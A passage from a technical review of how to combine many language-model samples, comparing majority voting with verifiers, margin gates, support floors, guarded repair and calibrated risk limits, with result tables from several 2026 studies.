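A gate at one third would therefore stay open for at least half of the 36 recoverable questions and close for at least half of the other 680. But the medians don't show how many of the remaining 340 or so also have small margins. In the worst case nearly all of them do, leaving 18 possible recoveries against 340 possible degradations. A selector would then need to be right about 95% of the time to break even, the same as with no gate.

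There is some evidence that a very narrow gate could do better. Cai and colleagues' best baseline using only vote counts had a net gain of four when it could override 0.5% of the questions, or about seven. Their main method had the same net gain but needed many extra solutions. Some of the baseline's gain may be luck, because it was the best of several on the test questions.

A small margin suggests that the majority answer is less reliable than usual. It doesn't show that a particular selector is more reliable than the majority on that question, and the second condition depends on that comparison.

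### A margin gate in workflow planning

In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a margin gate on 455 overrides, many more than Cai and colleagues had. They used DisasterBench, a benchmark in which a model plans disaster-response work by combining 26 software tools. One task calls for a high-resolution image and two analyses of it, one to outline objects and one to find landslides. A common wrong plan feeds the result of the first analysis into the second instead of giving both tools the image. A plan counts as right only if it exactly matches a reference checked by experts.

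GPT-4o-mini generated pools of plans for 183 tasks using three procedures. The open model Qwen3.5-9B ran the same three procedures twice, for a total of nine pools per task, or 1,647 cases. The majority plan was correct in 1,141 of them. In another 231, a correct plan was in the pool but lost the vote, and in 181 of those it was among the three plans with the most votes.

The selector, GPT-4o, received the task, the top three plans in shuffled order and the full specifications of the relevant tools. It was instructed to choose the plan that best satisfied the task, while checking that information passed correctly between the steps. It did not see the reference plan or any vote counts, so it could not tell whether a plan had 30 votes or two.

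Chen and colleagues first gave the verifier the 181 cases in which the majority was wrong and a right plan was in the top three. It chose correctly in 90, compared with 66 expected from random choice. It found the right plan 55% of the time when that plan ranked second and 32% when it ranked third. The verifier could not lower accuracy on this set, because every majority plan in it was wrong.

The result reversed when the verifier handled all 1,105 cases with at least two valid plans. It made the same 90 recoveries, but also 175 degradations and 190 changes from one wrong plan to another. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 64.1%. The verifier replaced 27% of the 638 right majority plans in these cases with wrong ones, and the 90 recoveries were enough to offset only 14%. Eight of the nine pools lost accuracy, four of them significantly at the 5% level. Strict grading explains little of the harm,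 because only 2.9% of the plans that replaced a right one had correct inputs at every step.

This verifier could already choose only from the top three plans. Vetoing every choice of the third-ranked plan would have reduced the net loss from 85 to about 37, leaving the 76 recoveries and about 113 degradations in which the verifier chose the runner-up. The verifier also favoured longer plans. Its choice had more steps than the majority plan in 53% of degradations and 28% of recoveries. Blocking all overrides that added steps would still have left about 65 recoveries and 83 degradations.

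The next table divides the results by vote margin.

| Vote margin | Right majority plans | Degradations | Share broken | Recoveries | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 51 | 22 | 43% | 21 | −1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 39 | 9 | 23% | 16 | +7 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 60 | 18 | 30% | 15 | −3 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 94 | 28 | 30% | 20 | −8 |
| 0.5 and above | 394 | 98 | 25% | 18 | −80 |

Nearly all of the net harm came from cases with a margin of at least 0.5, because most of the correct majority plans were there and the verifier had far more chances to replace one with a wrong plan. It was no more likely to make this mistake there than elsewhere. It replaced 25% of the correct plans in these cases, compared with 43% in the closest votes.

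Chen and colleagues then applied gates at different thresholds to the stored verdicts. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the net gain of the overrides that each gate blocked.

| Gate threshold | Overrides permitted | Recoveries | Degradations | Net gain | Net gain of blocked overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ties only) | 49 | 10 | 9 | +1 | −86 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 13 | 13 | 0 | −85 |
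| 0.10 | 118 | 22 | 24 | −2 | −83 |
| 0.15 | 147 | 31 | 27 | +4 | −89 |
| 0.20 | 178 | 37 | 34 | +3 | −88 |
| 0.30 | 231 | 53 | 51 | +2 | −87 |
| 0.40 | 271 | 66 | 63 | +3 | −88 |
| 0.50 | 321 | 76 | 88 | −12 | −73 |
| No gate | 455 | 90 | 175 | −85 | – |

Every gate easily meets the first condition, since the overrides it blocked had a net loss of at least 73. No gate clearly meets the second. At thresholds up to 0.40, recoveries and degradations are nearly equal in number, and the best gate gains only four answers out of 1,647 cases (p = 0.69). If a degradation counted even 1.2 times as much as a recovery, that gain would become a loss.

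Unlike the guard in Cai and colleagues' experiments, this gate changed the balance between recoveries and degradations. Recoveries rose from 34% to 53% of the overrides that changed whether the answer was right. But override precision rose only from 20% without a gate to 21% at a threshold of 0.15, because the gate mainly reduced the share of degradations and increased the share of overrides that had no effect on accuracy. In close votes, many of the verifier's overrides replaced one wrong plan with another. These made up 61% of the permitted overrides but only 33% of the blocked ones.

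Even the gain of four depends on choosing the threshold after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues therefore chose it on two of the three runs, tested it on the third, and repeated this with each run held out in turn. The gated verifier made 38 recoveries and 39 degradations, a net loss of one. A gate based on the number of votes instead of their share had a net loss of two. These totals are too small to rule out a modest gain or loss. All three runs used the same 183 tasks, so the test only measures how well a threshold carries over to a new run of those tasks. Carrying it over to new tasks could be harder.

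The verifier was not given the vote counts, and Chen and colleagues recommend that future selectors use them. In their experiment, a fixed gate added afterwards removed most of the damage but could not make this verifier more accurate than the vote in close cases.

### When checking near-ties helps

Two other studies from 2026 found large gains from intervening only in votes that one ballot could decide. For one of them, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven language models judge whether programs written by other models were correct. Shu then replaced one judge's ballot with a new one based on running about 20% of the benchmark's tests for each program.

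Replacing one ballot changes the number of "correct" votes by at most one. With seven judges, this can change the decision only if the vote was 4 to 3, because the winning side of a 5-to-2 vote would still have at least four votes. A gate that runs the tests only after 4-to-3 votes therefore gives the same decisions as replacing a ballot every time, with fewer test runs.

When six judges vote and ties count as "incorrect", one replacement can change the outcome of a 3-to-3 vote or a 4-to-2 vote for "correct", but not of a 4-to-2 vote for "incorrect". The gate therefore has to use the direction of the vote as well as its margin.

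Whether the new ballot helps depends on accuracy. After a 4-to-3 vote, a randomly chosen judge is on the winning side with probability 4/7. If so, the new ballot decides the result, and otherwise nothing changes. The expected gain on these votes is therefore

4/7 × (accuracy of the new ballot − accuracy of the majority).

On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two programming benchmarks, 525 of the 3,241 votes were 4 to 3. In these votes, the majority answer was correct 62.1% of the time and the answer chosen by the tests was correct 81.7% of the time, with a gain of 11.2 points. Across the study's three main configurations, the gain on one-vote margins ranged from 10.4 to 23.3 points.

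If the tests always replace a judge on the winning side, they decide every 4-to-3 vote. This gate raised overall accuracy from the majority's 82.44% to 85.62%, with the tests run for 16.2% of the programs. Following the tests every time reached 87.60%, because the overrides that the gate blocked would have gained about 64 more correct decisions. In Chen and colleagues' work, by contrast, the selector was harmful without a gate and roughly neutral with one.

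The tests were unusually strong evidence because they came from the same set that defined whether a program was correct. They could miss a bug, but they would never reject a correct program. Shu notes that other verifiers may not have this advantage.

The second study shows the same gate can do harm. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) drew seven solutions from one model and replaced one with a solution from a second model, the verifier. Shu used an answer key to count each solution as a vote for "right" or "wrong". The mathematics problems came from MATH-500 and the programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The table covers the cases with a 4-to-3 vote.

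| Sampled model | Verifier | Task | Cases | Majority accuracy | Verifier accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Maths | 59 | 44.1% | 86.4% | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Maths | 51 | 74.5% | 54.9% | −11.2 points |
| Doubao 1.5 Lite | GPT-5.4 | Programming | 36 | 66.7% | 97.2% | +17.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | GPT-4.1 mini | Programming | 14 | 78.6% | 35.7% | −24.5 points |

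In every row, the gain is 4/7 of the difference between the two accuracies. The verifier helps if it beats the majority on these votes, and its overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it does. GPT-4.1 mini was right on about 87% of all programming cases, almost the same as the model it was checking, but on only five of the 14 close votes. Those 14 cases came from nine tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

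### How right-or-wrong votes change the result

Converting answers into "right" and "wrong" treats all wrong answers as one group. A real majority vote has no answer key, so it counts each answer separately. In the ticket question, suppose four of seven samples give the correct answer, 38.40, two give 40 and one gives 48. A verifier then replaces one of the votes for 38.40 with a wrong answer, 41.60. If votes are counted only as right or wrong, the correct answer goes from winning 4–3 to losing 3–4. In a real majority vote, 38.40 still wins with three votes, ahead of 40 with two.

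In right-or-wrong voting, a wrong verdict does more harm than a wrong answer usually would, because it is counted together with all the other errors. This kind of voting can also misclassify the initial result. If three of seven samples give the correct answer, 38.40, and the other four are split among different wrong answers, the vote over the answers themselves is right, but the right-or-wrong vote is 3 to 4.

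Shu recounted the mathematics results using the actual answers. In this count, a single replacement can change the result when the margin is two votes or less, because it can move a vote from one answer to another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash checking GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 15.0 points in the 158 of 570 cases with such margins, compared with 24.2 points in 59 cases before the recount. Over all 570 cases, the improvement rose from about 2.5 points to 4.2. With the roles reversed, the loss shrank from 11.2 points to 0.9 and was no longer significant.

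The recount may exaggerate the benefit of breaking ties because it counted every tie as wrong, whereas a real system would return one of the tied answers and sometimes be right. Even an extra sample from GPT-4o-mini itself, which had no effect on the right-or-wrong votes, gained 4.5 points. The programming results could not be recounted because the stored data did not include the programs.

The study with seven judges doesn't have this problem, because its judges voted "correct" or "incorrect" on a single program. But those judges could reach the right verdict by rejecting a wrong program, without producing a working one, while a selector has to replace a wrong answer with a right one. In the workflow study, GPT-4o often replaced a wrong plan with another wrong plan, which can't happen when there are only two possible verdicts.

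### Dropping rare answers before scoring

The algorithm in *Best-of-Majority* uses a support floor but no margin gate. It draws N samples and drops every answer whose share of the votes is below α. A reward model then gives each remaining solution a numerical score, and the algorithm returns the answer with the highest score. With α at zero, it chooses the highest-scoring answer from the whole pool. The general version can return several answers, and a question counts as solved if any of them is right.

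The theory explains why rare answers are especially risky. It assumes that true quality and the reward model's scores both run from 0 to 1, that one answer is uniquely best with a quality of 1, and that the average squared error of the scores is at most ε². The average weights each answer by its probability of being sampled. An answer with probability p and an error of Δ contributes p·Δ² to it, so

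Δ ≤ ε / √p.

If the reward model's mean squared error ε² is 0.01, it can overrate an answer with a 25% probability by at most 0.2, but it can overrate one with a 1% probability by as much as 1, the full range of the scores. A low average error therefore does little to limit the errors in the scores of rare answers.

Let π be the probability that a sample gives the best answer, and ε₀ the error in that answer's score. The main theorem sets the floor at α = ¾π. The expected shortfall in quality is then at most

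ε₀ + √(4ε²/π) + (5/π)·e^(−πN/32).

The proof first shows that a large enough pool separates common answers from rare ones. The best answer, which has probability π, almost certainly passes a floor of ¾π, and any answer with probability below ¼π almost certainly fails it. The last term of the bound covers the chance that this separation fails, and it vanishes as N grows. If the selector picks a different answer, that answer's score must be at least 1 − ε₀. Because its probability is at least ¼π, its score can exceed its true quality by at most √(4ε²/π). Its true quality is therefore below 1 by at most the sum of the bound's first two terms.

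Other theorems in the paper give limits for the alternatives. Plain majority voting, like score-weighted voting, can have a constant shortfall however many samples it uses. Choosing the highest score can have a constant shortfall when N is below 1/π, because the best answer may be missing from the pool. With more samples, its worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to √(N·ε²), up to a constant limit, so more sampling can make it worse. The final theorem shows that when π is at most one half, no method can improve on the first two terms of the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

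These guarantees are limited in practice because the floor depends on π, the right answer's probability, which varies between questions and is unknown without the answer. In the ticket example, π = 7/24 would give a floor of 22%, or six of the 24 votes, so 38.40 would pass. On a question where the right answer has a probability of 10%, the same floor would probably remove it. The bound also requires very large pools. With π at 10%, the last term falls below 0.01 only after about 2,700 samples.

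The floor also doesn't protect against common wrong answers that the reward model overrates. If the reward model gives 40 a perfect score in the ticket example, ε² is at least 11/24, or about 0.46, and the bound on the shortfall is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem also does not show that the algorithm will beat the majority vote on questions the vote already gets right.

The paper's tests used much lower floors than the theory suggests for most questions. Qwen3-4B generated 500 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, scored them. An answer's score was the average score of its solutions.

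| Minimum share of votes | Minimum votes out of 500 | Accuracy | Right answers compared with the reward model alone | Right answers compared with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 83.6% | – | −14 |
| 0.3% | 2 | 86.0% | +12 | −2 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 86.8% | +16 | +2 |
| 0.7% | 4 | 86.6% | +15 | +1 |
| 1.1% | 6 | 86.6% | +15 | +1 |
| 1.5% | 8 | 87.4% | +19 | +5 |
| Majority vote | – | 86.4% | +14 | – |

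Dropping answers that appeared only once removed most of the reward model's disadvantage, but still left it two correct answers behind the vote. Higher floors beat the vote by one to five correct answers out of 500. As with the workflow gates, support floors clearly improve on the unguarded selector but only slightly on the majority vote. The best floor was also chosen on the test problems themselves, so its five-answer lead may not carry over to new problems.

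The advantage over the reward model alone was more consistent as pools grew. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer tended to fall as the pool increased from 100 to 2,000 samples. With the floor, accuracy stayed roughly stable and was higher than both alternatives from 200 samples onwards.

A support floor chosen for larger pools has no effect on smaller ones. In a pool of 24, a single vote is already about 4% of the total, so a floor of 1.5% blocks nothing. Requiring two votes would raise the floor to about 8% and remove some uncommon but correct answers.

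## Checks on the replacement and limits on harm

Vote counts show how often a model reached an answer, but not whether the working behind it is sound. Another kind of guard checks the working and allows an override only if the replacement passes tests such as correct arithmetic. These checks can block many harmful overrides, but measuring how many still get through requires labelled questions, often more than the usual benchmarks contain.

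### Guarded Repair

In *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, Xia (2026) describes a system that starts from one stored solution, not from a vote. The stored answer takes the place of the majority answer, and the system keeps it unless a replacement passes a set of checks. Xia's aim is to maximise F, the number of wrong answers fixed, while limiting B, the number of right answers broken:

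maximise F subject to B ≤ ε.

The system has three stages:

1. The trigger applies fixed rules to the stored solution. It asks for a repair if the solution is empty, contains an arithmetic error or a contradiction, seems to misuse a quantity (for example, by ignoring the word "each"), or has a low consistency score. Otherwise the stored answer stands.
2. The generator, a second language model, writes up to three replacements, one at a time. The first prompt offers the trigger's diagnosis as a hint. The second asks for concise arithmetic and tells the model to keep the original answer if it is defensible. The third asks for a fresh solution and treats the stored one only as a warning.
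3. The acceptance checks reject a replacement that leaves the answer unchanged, has no clear final answer, or raises a serious warning about its use of quantities. An equation check also looks for a step that derives the final answer. "276/12 = 23" supports an answer of 23, but "Time saved = 64" does not support 64, which the model could have copied from the problem.

The system returns the first replacement that passes, or the stored answer if none does. It uses no trained verifier or prompted judge. It does not estimate B, so ε is a goal it cannot enforce.

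DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced the stored answers to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and got 95.60% right, leaving 58 errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the replacements, and the system accepted 20 of them. Of these, 17 corrected wrong answers, three replaced wrong answers with other wrong answers, and none replaced a right answer. Xia compared the system with simpler uses of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | Calls to second model | Fixed | Broken | Net gain | Accuracy |
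|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every stored answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.60% |
| Re-solve every question | 1,319 | 13 | 47 | −34 | 93.03% |
| Re-solve triggered questions only | 508 | 13 | 7 | +6 | 96.06% |
| Three attempts with checks, without showing the stored solution | 1,498 | 12 | 3 | +9 | 96.29% |
| Guarded Repair | 1,498 | 17 | 0 | +17 | 96.89% |

Guarded Repair does better than both keeping every answer and revising every answer, the two baselines Zhang recommends for a gate on revisions. The trigger seems to account for most of the reduction in harm, because re-solving only the triggered questions fixed as many wrong answers as re-solving every question and broke 40 fewer correct ones.

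Xia calls the second model the stronger one, but when it re-solved every question, it got only 93.03% right, fewer than the first model. Guarded Repair limits replacements to four short steps and 768 tokens, and similar limits on the re-solving runs could explain the low score. A second model that was more accurate in this format would probably change fewer than 47 correct answers to wrong ones.

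### Right replacements that the checks rejected

The 58 wrong answers on GSM8K had four different outcomes:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| The trigger did not ask for a repair | 15 |
| The second model wrote no right replacement | 18 |
| The checks rejected a right replacement | 8 |
| The system fixed the answer | 17 |

Zhang points out that spotting a wrong answer and predicting a useful revision are different tasks. Here the trigger caught 43 of the 58 wrong answers, but the second model found the right answer in only 25 of those cases. The checks then rejected eight of those 25 correct answers.

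One of the eight was a question about a daily calorie deficit. The stored answer was 31, and the replacement correctly calculated 105,000/200 = 525. The system rejected it because of a warning that a number might refer to the wrong quantity. On another question, similar warnings protected the correct stored answer of 803 by blocking a replacement of 760.42, which was based on a different interpretation of the interest. Relaxing the rules might therefore recover some right answers and lose others. Xia examined 50 of the warnings about stored solutions and judged 44 harmless.

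The checks can also pass a wrong replacement whose arithmetic is correct. In a question about juggling, the replacement counted two balls that were no longer available because the crowd had caught them. It gave 6 instead of 4, and the system accepted it. The stored answer was also wrong, so the replacement did no harm.

### Ablations and repeated runs

Xia removed or changed parts of the system to see which mattered, and repeated the main run three times with the same stored solutions.

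| Version | Replacements accepted | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| First repeat | 22 | 19 | 0 |
| Second repeat | 18 | 13 | 1 |
| Third repeat | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| One attempt | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Two attempts | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| No check on quantities | 16 | 14 | 0 |
| No equation check | 22 | 15 | 2 |
| Looser rule for missing quantities | 22 | 17 | 0 |

Xia concludes that the equation check and the quantity check both help. But the second model evidently wrote different replacements in different runs, even at a temperature of zero. Removing a check reduced the number accepted from 20 to 16, which could not have happened with the same replacements. A third attempt also could not have prevented the two broken answers in the two-attempt version, because the system makes a third attempt only after rejecting the first two.

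The version without the equation check fixed 15 answers and broke two, which is within the range of the repeated runs. The results for the version without the quantity check are also within that range, so these comparisons don't show how much either check contributes. The number of attempts probably matters, since the versions with one or two attempts fixed fewer answers than any version with three.

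The same caution applies to showing the second model the stored solution. The system fixed 12 answers and broke three without the stored solution, which is almost the same as the third repeat of the full system, which fixed 12 and broke two.

The system also did harm when Xia changed the questions. In a first sample of 1,000 problems from ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the stored answers came from the much weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B. The system fixed 92 answers and broke none, raising accuracy from 78.4% to 87.6%. From this sample, Xia calculated that the true rate of broken answers was probably no higher than 0.30% of questions. Three more samples of 1,000 problems had two, four and six broken answers. The average over all four samples was three, or 0.30%, so the first sample was probably lucky. The samples overlap because they came from a pool of only 2,147 problems, so they are not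 fully independent.

These results may not carry over to overriding a vote. Voting already removes many arithmetic slips, and the shared misreadings that survive it can have correct arithmetic. There would then be fewer errors for an arithmetic check to catch, and checks on how a solution uses quantities would matter more.

### Setting a threshold on separate data

An operator who wants an actual limit on harm needs to measure it on labelled questions kept apart from the final test. The procedure, known as calibration, has four steps:

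1. Fix the model, prompts, pool size and selector, and list the thresholds to consider, such as minimum levels of selector confidence.
2. Choose the tolerated level of harm, α, and the acceptable probability of exceeding it by mistake, δ.
3. Run the selector on the calibration questions and count overrides and degradations at each threshold.
4. Allow a threshold only if the data show that its true harm is probably at most α. If no threshold passes, keep the majority answer on every question.

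A selector that rarely overrides the majority answer can easily meet a limit on the degradation rate. If it overrides one question in 200, it breaks at most 0.5% of all answers, even if every override is a degradation. A limit on the share of overrides that are degradations is more demanding, because a selector can't meet it just by overriding rarely.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a general method for the fourth step. It treats each threshold as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the threshold's true harm is above α, and the threshold passes only if the data reject this. Suppose m overrides include k degradations. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer if the true share were exactly α:

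p = P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ k).

Testing several thresholds makes a false pass more likely. The Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing can use the full δ for each test because it tests the thresholds in an order chosen in advance, usually from the strictest down, and stops at the first failure.

An invented calibration run shows the difference. The tolerated share of degradations is 10%, and δ is 5%.

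| Minimum confidence | Overrides | Degradations | Observed share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.034 |
| 0.85 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 0.035 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 9 | 7.5% | 0.229 |

Fixed-sequence testing passes the top three thresholds and stops at 0.80, so the operator can use 0.85. The observed share at 0.80 is below 10%, but it is too close to that limit to pass with a sample of this size. With the Bonferroni correction, a threshold would need a p-value of at most 0.0125 to pass. None would, so the operator would keep every majority answer.

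A fixed sequence can also fail if its first threshold is too strict. If that threshold allowed only ten overrides, its p-value would be 0.35 even if all ten were good, and testing would stop. In their image classification example, Angelopoulos and colleagues excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 cases.

*Learn then Test* assumes that the calibration questions are independent draws from the same population as future questions, and that nobody has used the calibration labels to choose the thresholds or their order. If both hold, the chance of passing any threshold whose harm exceeds α is at most δ, however good or bad the selector is.

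*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) applies the method to reasoning models that may stop before finishing. If no early stopping rule passes, the model reasons to the end, so it loses none of the right answers that full reasoning would give. The equivalent for a selector is to keep the majority answer, which cannot cause a degradation.

### Limits that hold on average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler rule for some measures of harm. Let the loss on a question be one if an override breaks a right answer and zero otherwise. With n calibration questions, the operator chooses the lowest threshold at which

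(degradations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

and this also holds at every stricter threshold. With 1,319 questions and a limit of 0.5%, the chosen threshold may have up to five degradations.

The rule assumes that the calibration and future questions are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. It also requires that the loss on a question never increases as the threshold becomes stricter. That holds if a stricter threshold only cancels overrides and never changes which answer the selector proposes.

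But the guarantee is weaker than the one from *Learn then Test*. It limits the average harm over many possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may do more harm than α. It also doesn't cover the share of overrides that are degradations, because a stricter threshold can raise that share by cancelling good overrides and leaving bad ones. The 2022 paper proves that the rule can fail by almost any amount for measures that behave this way.

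Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the approach to such measures, including the error rate among accepted answers. The extended guarantee depends on how stable the chosen threshold is, so the limit on harm becomes looser if adding or removing one labelled question could move the threshold a long way.

### Fifty-nine overrides without a mistake

When none of m overrides is a degradation, the upper limit on the true share at 95% confidence is

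1 − 0.05^(1/m).

Seven clean overrides are therefore still consistent with a true share of harmful overrides as high as about 35%. For the 20 in Xia's main GSM8K run, the limit is about 14% of overrides, whereas Xia's much lower limit of 0.23% is a share of all questions. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 clean overrides, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the selector overrides one question in 200, it would need to run on about 11,800 questions, nearly nine times the size of the GSM8K test set.

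A single degradation raises the requirement considerably.

| Degradations seen | Overrides needed for a 20% limit | For a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | Questions for a 5% limit, at one override in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 | 11,800 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 | 18,600 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 | 24,800 |

It takes less evidence to show that a selector has a net gain than to show that it rarely does harm. Five recoveries and no degradations are enough for a significant net gain in a one-sided sign test at the 5% level.

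Only the overridden questions affect the share, so people would have to check 59 answers rather than 11,800. Running the method on all 11,800 questions is harder to avoid. Cai and colleagues' main method took eight to 12 hours or more on GSM8K, so this many questions would take at least 70 to 110 hours.

Splitting a benchmark leaves even fewer overrides in each portion. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses separate portions, with 10% for selecting candidate thresholds, 35% for certifying a safe starting point, 25% for final calibration and 30% for testing. A 25% portion of the GSM8K test set is about 330 questions, which would contain fewer than two overrides at a rate of one in 200.

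### Seven clean overrides chosen on the test set

A result from Cai and colleagues shows why the calibration data must be separate from the test questions. They tried many settings on the GSM8K test questions, and the best one, for a guarded reranker, made six recoveries and no degradations. Its seventh override replaced one wrong answer with another, and accuracy rose from 94.77% to 95.22%.

The 35% limit for seven overrides with no degradations applies only to a setting chosen in advance. If each override has a 20% chance of being a degradation, a setting with seven overrides has a 21% chance of showing none. With 20 such settings, all independent, the chance that at least one shows none is 99%. Settings tested on the same questions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the best result in a search still understates the harm.

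When Cai and colleagues merged in the extra votes, the guarded method's lead over the plain vote shrank from six answers to one. Its accuracy fell to 94.31%, with two answers fixed and 14 broken compared with its earlier output. The extra votes had also made the plain vote worse, so the guard was not responsible for the whole fall. Cai and colleagues say the setting would need to be chosen on separate data and tested again. Chen and colleagues' margin gate also lost its small gain on held-out runs.

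### Calibrated proofs

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) combine calibration with evidence from formal proofs. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They sampled 32 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 378 MATH-500 problems with short answers. A second model translated the four most common answers to each problem into Lean statements, and a program tried to prove them.

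A proof was much more reliable when the proved answer also had many votes. When proved answers held at least 75% of the samples, the proved answer with the most votes was right 96% of the time. When they held less than 25%, it was right only 20% of the time. A proved answer can be wrong because Lean checks the translated statement, which may not express the original question. In a manual audit of 45 proofs, many statements were true but irrelevant. Bourigault and colleagues estimate that only about 43% of all proved statements were faithful to their problems.

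In one geometry problem, the right answer, 16√3, had 88% of the votes, but its translation failed. The wrong answer, 16, had 3% of the votes, and Lean proved its translation, which stated only that 16 equals 16. A selector that followed every proof would have replaced the right answer with the wrong one. Selecting the proved answer whenever there was one, and voting otherwise, gave an average accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 91.0% for voting alone.

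Bourigault and colleagues accepted a proved answer only if enough votes had valid translations, enough had proofs, and the proved answer led the most common unproved one by a large enough margin. They considered 125 combinations of thresholds, aiming for an error rate of at most 15% among accepted answers with 95% confidence. They repeated the analysis on 20 random splits of the same problems, using 151 problems for calibration in each.

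With a Bonferroni correction over all 125 combinations, no combination passed on any split. Each test had to meet a level of 0.05/125 = 0.0004, which requires at least 49 accepted answers even when none is wrong. Only about 32 of the 151 problems qualified, so a combination would have failed even with no errors.

The alternative was to choose one combination on 76 separate development problems and test only that one on the calibration set. With a single test at the 5% level, a combination that accepts 32 answers can make one error and still pass. The chosen combination passed on 12 of the 20 splits. On those splits, the method accepted about 21% of the test problems and got 93.2% of the accepted ones right.

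Using the vote for the remaining problems gave an overall accuracy of 0.905, compared with 0.910 for voting alone. This small difference is not good evidence of harm, because 0.905 is an average over the 12 successful splits and 0.910 is an average over all 20.

The method also had little opportunity to overturn the vote. If the required margin is zero or more, the accepted answer must already lead the vote or tie for first place. Only one of the five margin settings, −0.5, allowed an answer that was behind. The calibration therefore mostly identified majority answers that were safe to keep, which helps in deciding when to trust an answer but does not improve accuracy.

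A better translator made calibration much easier. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model specialised in formal proofs, raised the share of problems with a proved answer from 28% to 79%. Even the Bonferroni version then passed on 17 of the 20 splits, accepting about 48% of test problems with 98% accuracy.

### When the model or the questions change

A calibrated limit applies to the whole system that produced it, including the model, prompts and selector, and to questions like those in the calibration set. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate the exchangeability assumption. Bourigault and colleagues warn that their guarantee no longer holds if the questions change.

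Even improving the model can push the selector past the limit. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 20% of questions, and the selector makes 19 recoveries for every degradation. If it never replaces one wrong answer with another, 5% of its overrides are degradations. A better model then reduces the share of wrong majorities to 5%, while the selector still recovers the same fraction of wrong majorities and degrades the same fraction of right ones. Because there are now a quarter as many wrong majorities and more right ones, the ratio of degradations to recoveries rises from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, and 20% of overrides are degradations.

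Bourigault and colleagues also tried harder problems, from the AMC and AIME competitions. Voting was right only 40% of the time, and only about 11% of the test problems had a proved answer that the method could consider. No combination of thresholds met a 10% limit on errors, so the procedure correctly kept the vote, but it therefore didn't improve accuracy on the questions where the vote was weakest.

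Replacing one component can have unexpected effects. A larger specialised translator, with 32 billion parameters, proved answers to only 64% of the MATH-500 problems, and the Bonferroni version passed on 13 splits instead of 17. When Xia replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro with local Qwen2.5 models, the number of ASDiv answers fixed fell from 92 to 27 with the 7-billion-parameter model and to 23 with the 14-billion-parameter model. Neither model turned any right answers into wrong ones, but they made only 36 and 30 replacements respectively, so the true share of harmful replacements could be as high as 8% and 10%.

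Calibrating separately for each type of question would protect against changes in the mix of question types, but each type would then need its own evidence. Ten subjects with a 5% limit in each would require at least 590 clean overrides in total. At one override per 200 questions, collecting them would take about 118,000 questions.

After deployment, an operator can also track how often the selector overrides the vote. This requires no labels, and a change in the rate may be an early sign of trouble. But the rate can stay the same while more of the overrides become degradations, and detecting that requires checking the overridden answers. A service that handles 10,000 questions a day and overrides one in 200 would produce 50 overrides a day, enough to repeat the 59-override test every two days.

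## What guards give up: correct minorities and confidently wrong majorities

Guards block recoveries as well as degradations. This tradeoff was worthwhile for the weak verifier in Chen and colleagues' planning study. It would be less worthwhile for a selector that is usually right, for tasks where correct answers rarely match each other, or for questions on which nearly every sample makes the same mistake.

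### Trained selectors without a hard guard

AggLM, the aggregator from Zhao and colleagues, has no support floor or margin gate. Its caution comes from its training data, which mixes sets of eight solutions whose majority answer is wrong (hard sets) with sets whose majority answer is right (easy sets). Training rewards the model for abandoning the majority answer on hard sets and keeping it on easy ones.

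Zhao and colleagues kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones. The table shows accuracy on four mathematics contests, two of them from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with solutions from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Aggregator before training | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
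| No easy sets | 64.2% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 5 easy sets per 100 hard | 68.9% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| 50 easy sets per 100 hard | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| All easy sets (270 per 100 hard) | 66.2% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 28.9% |

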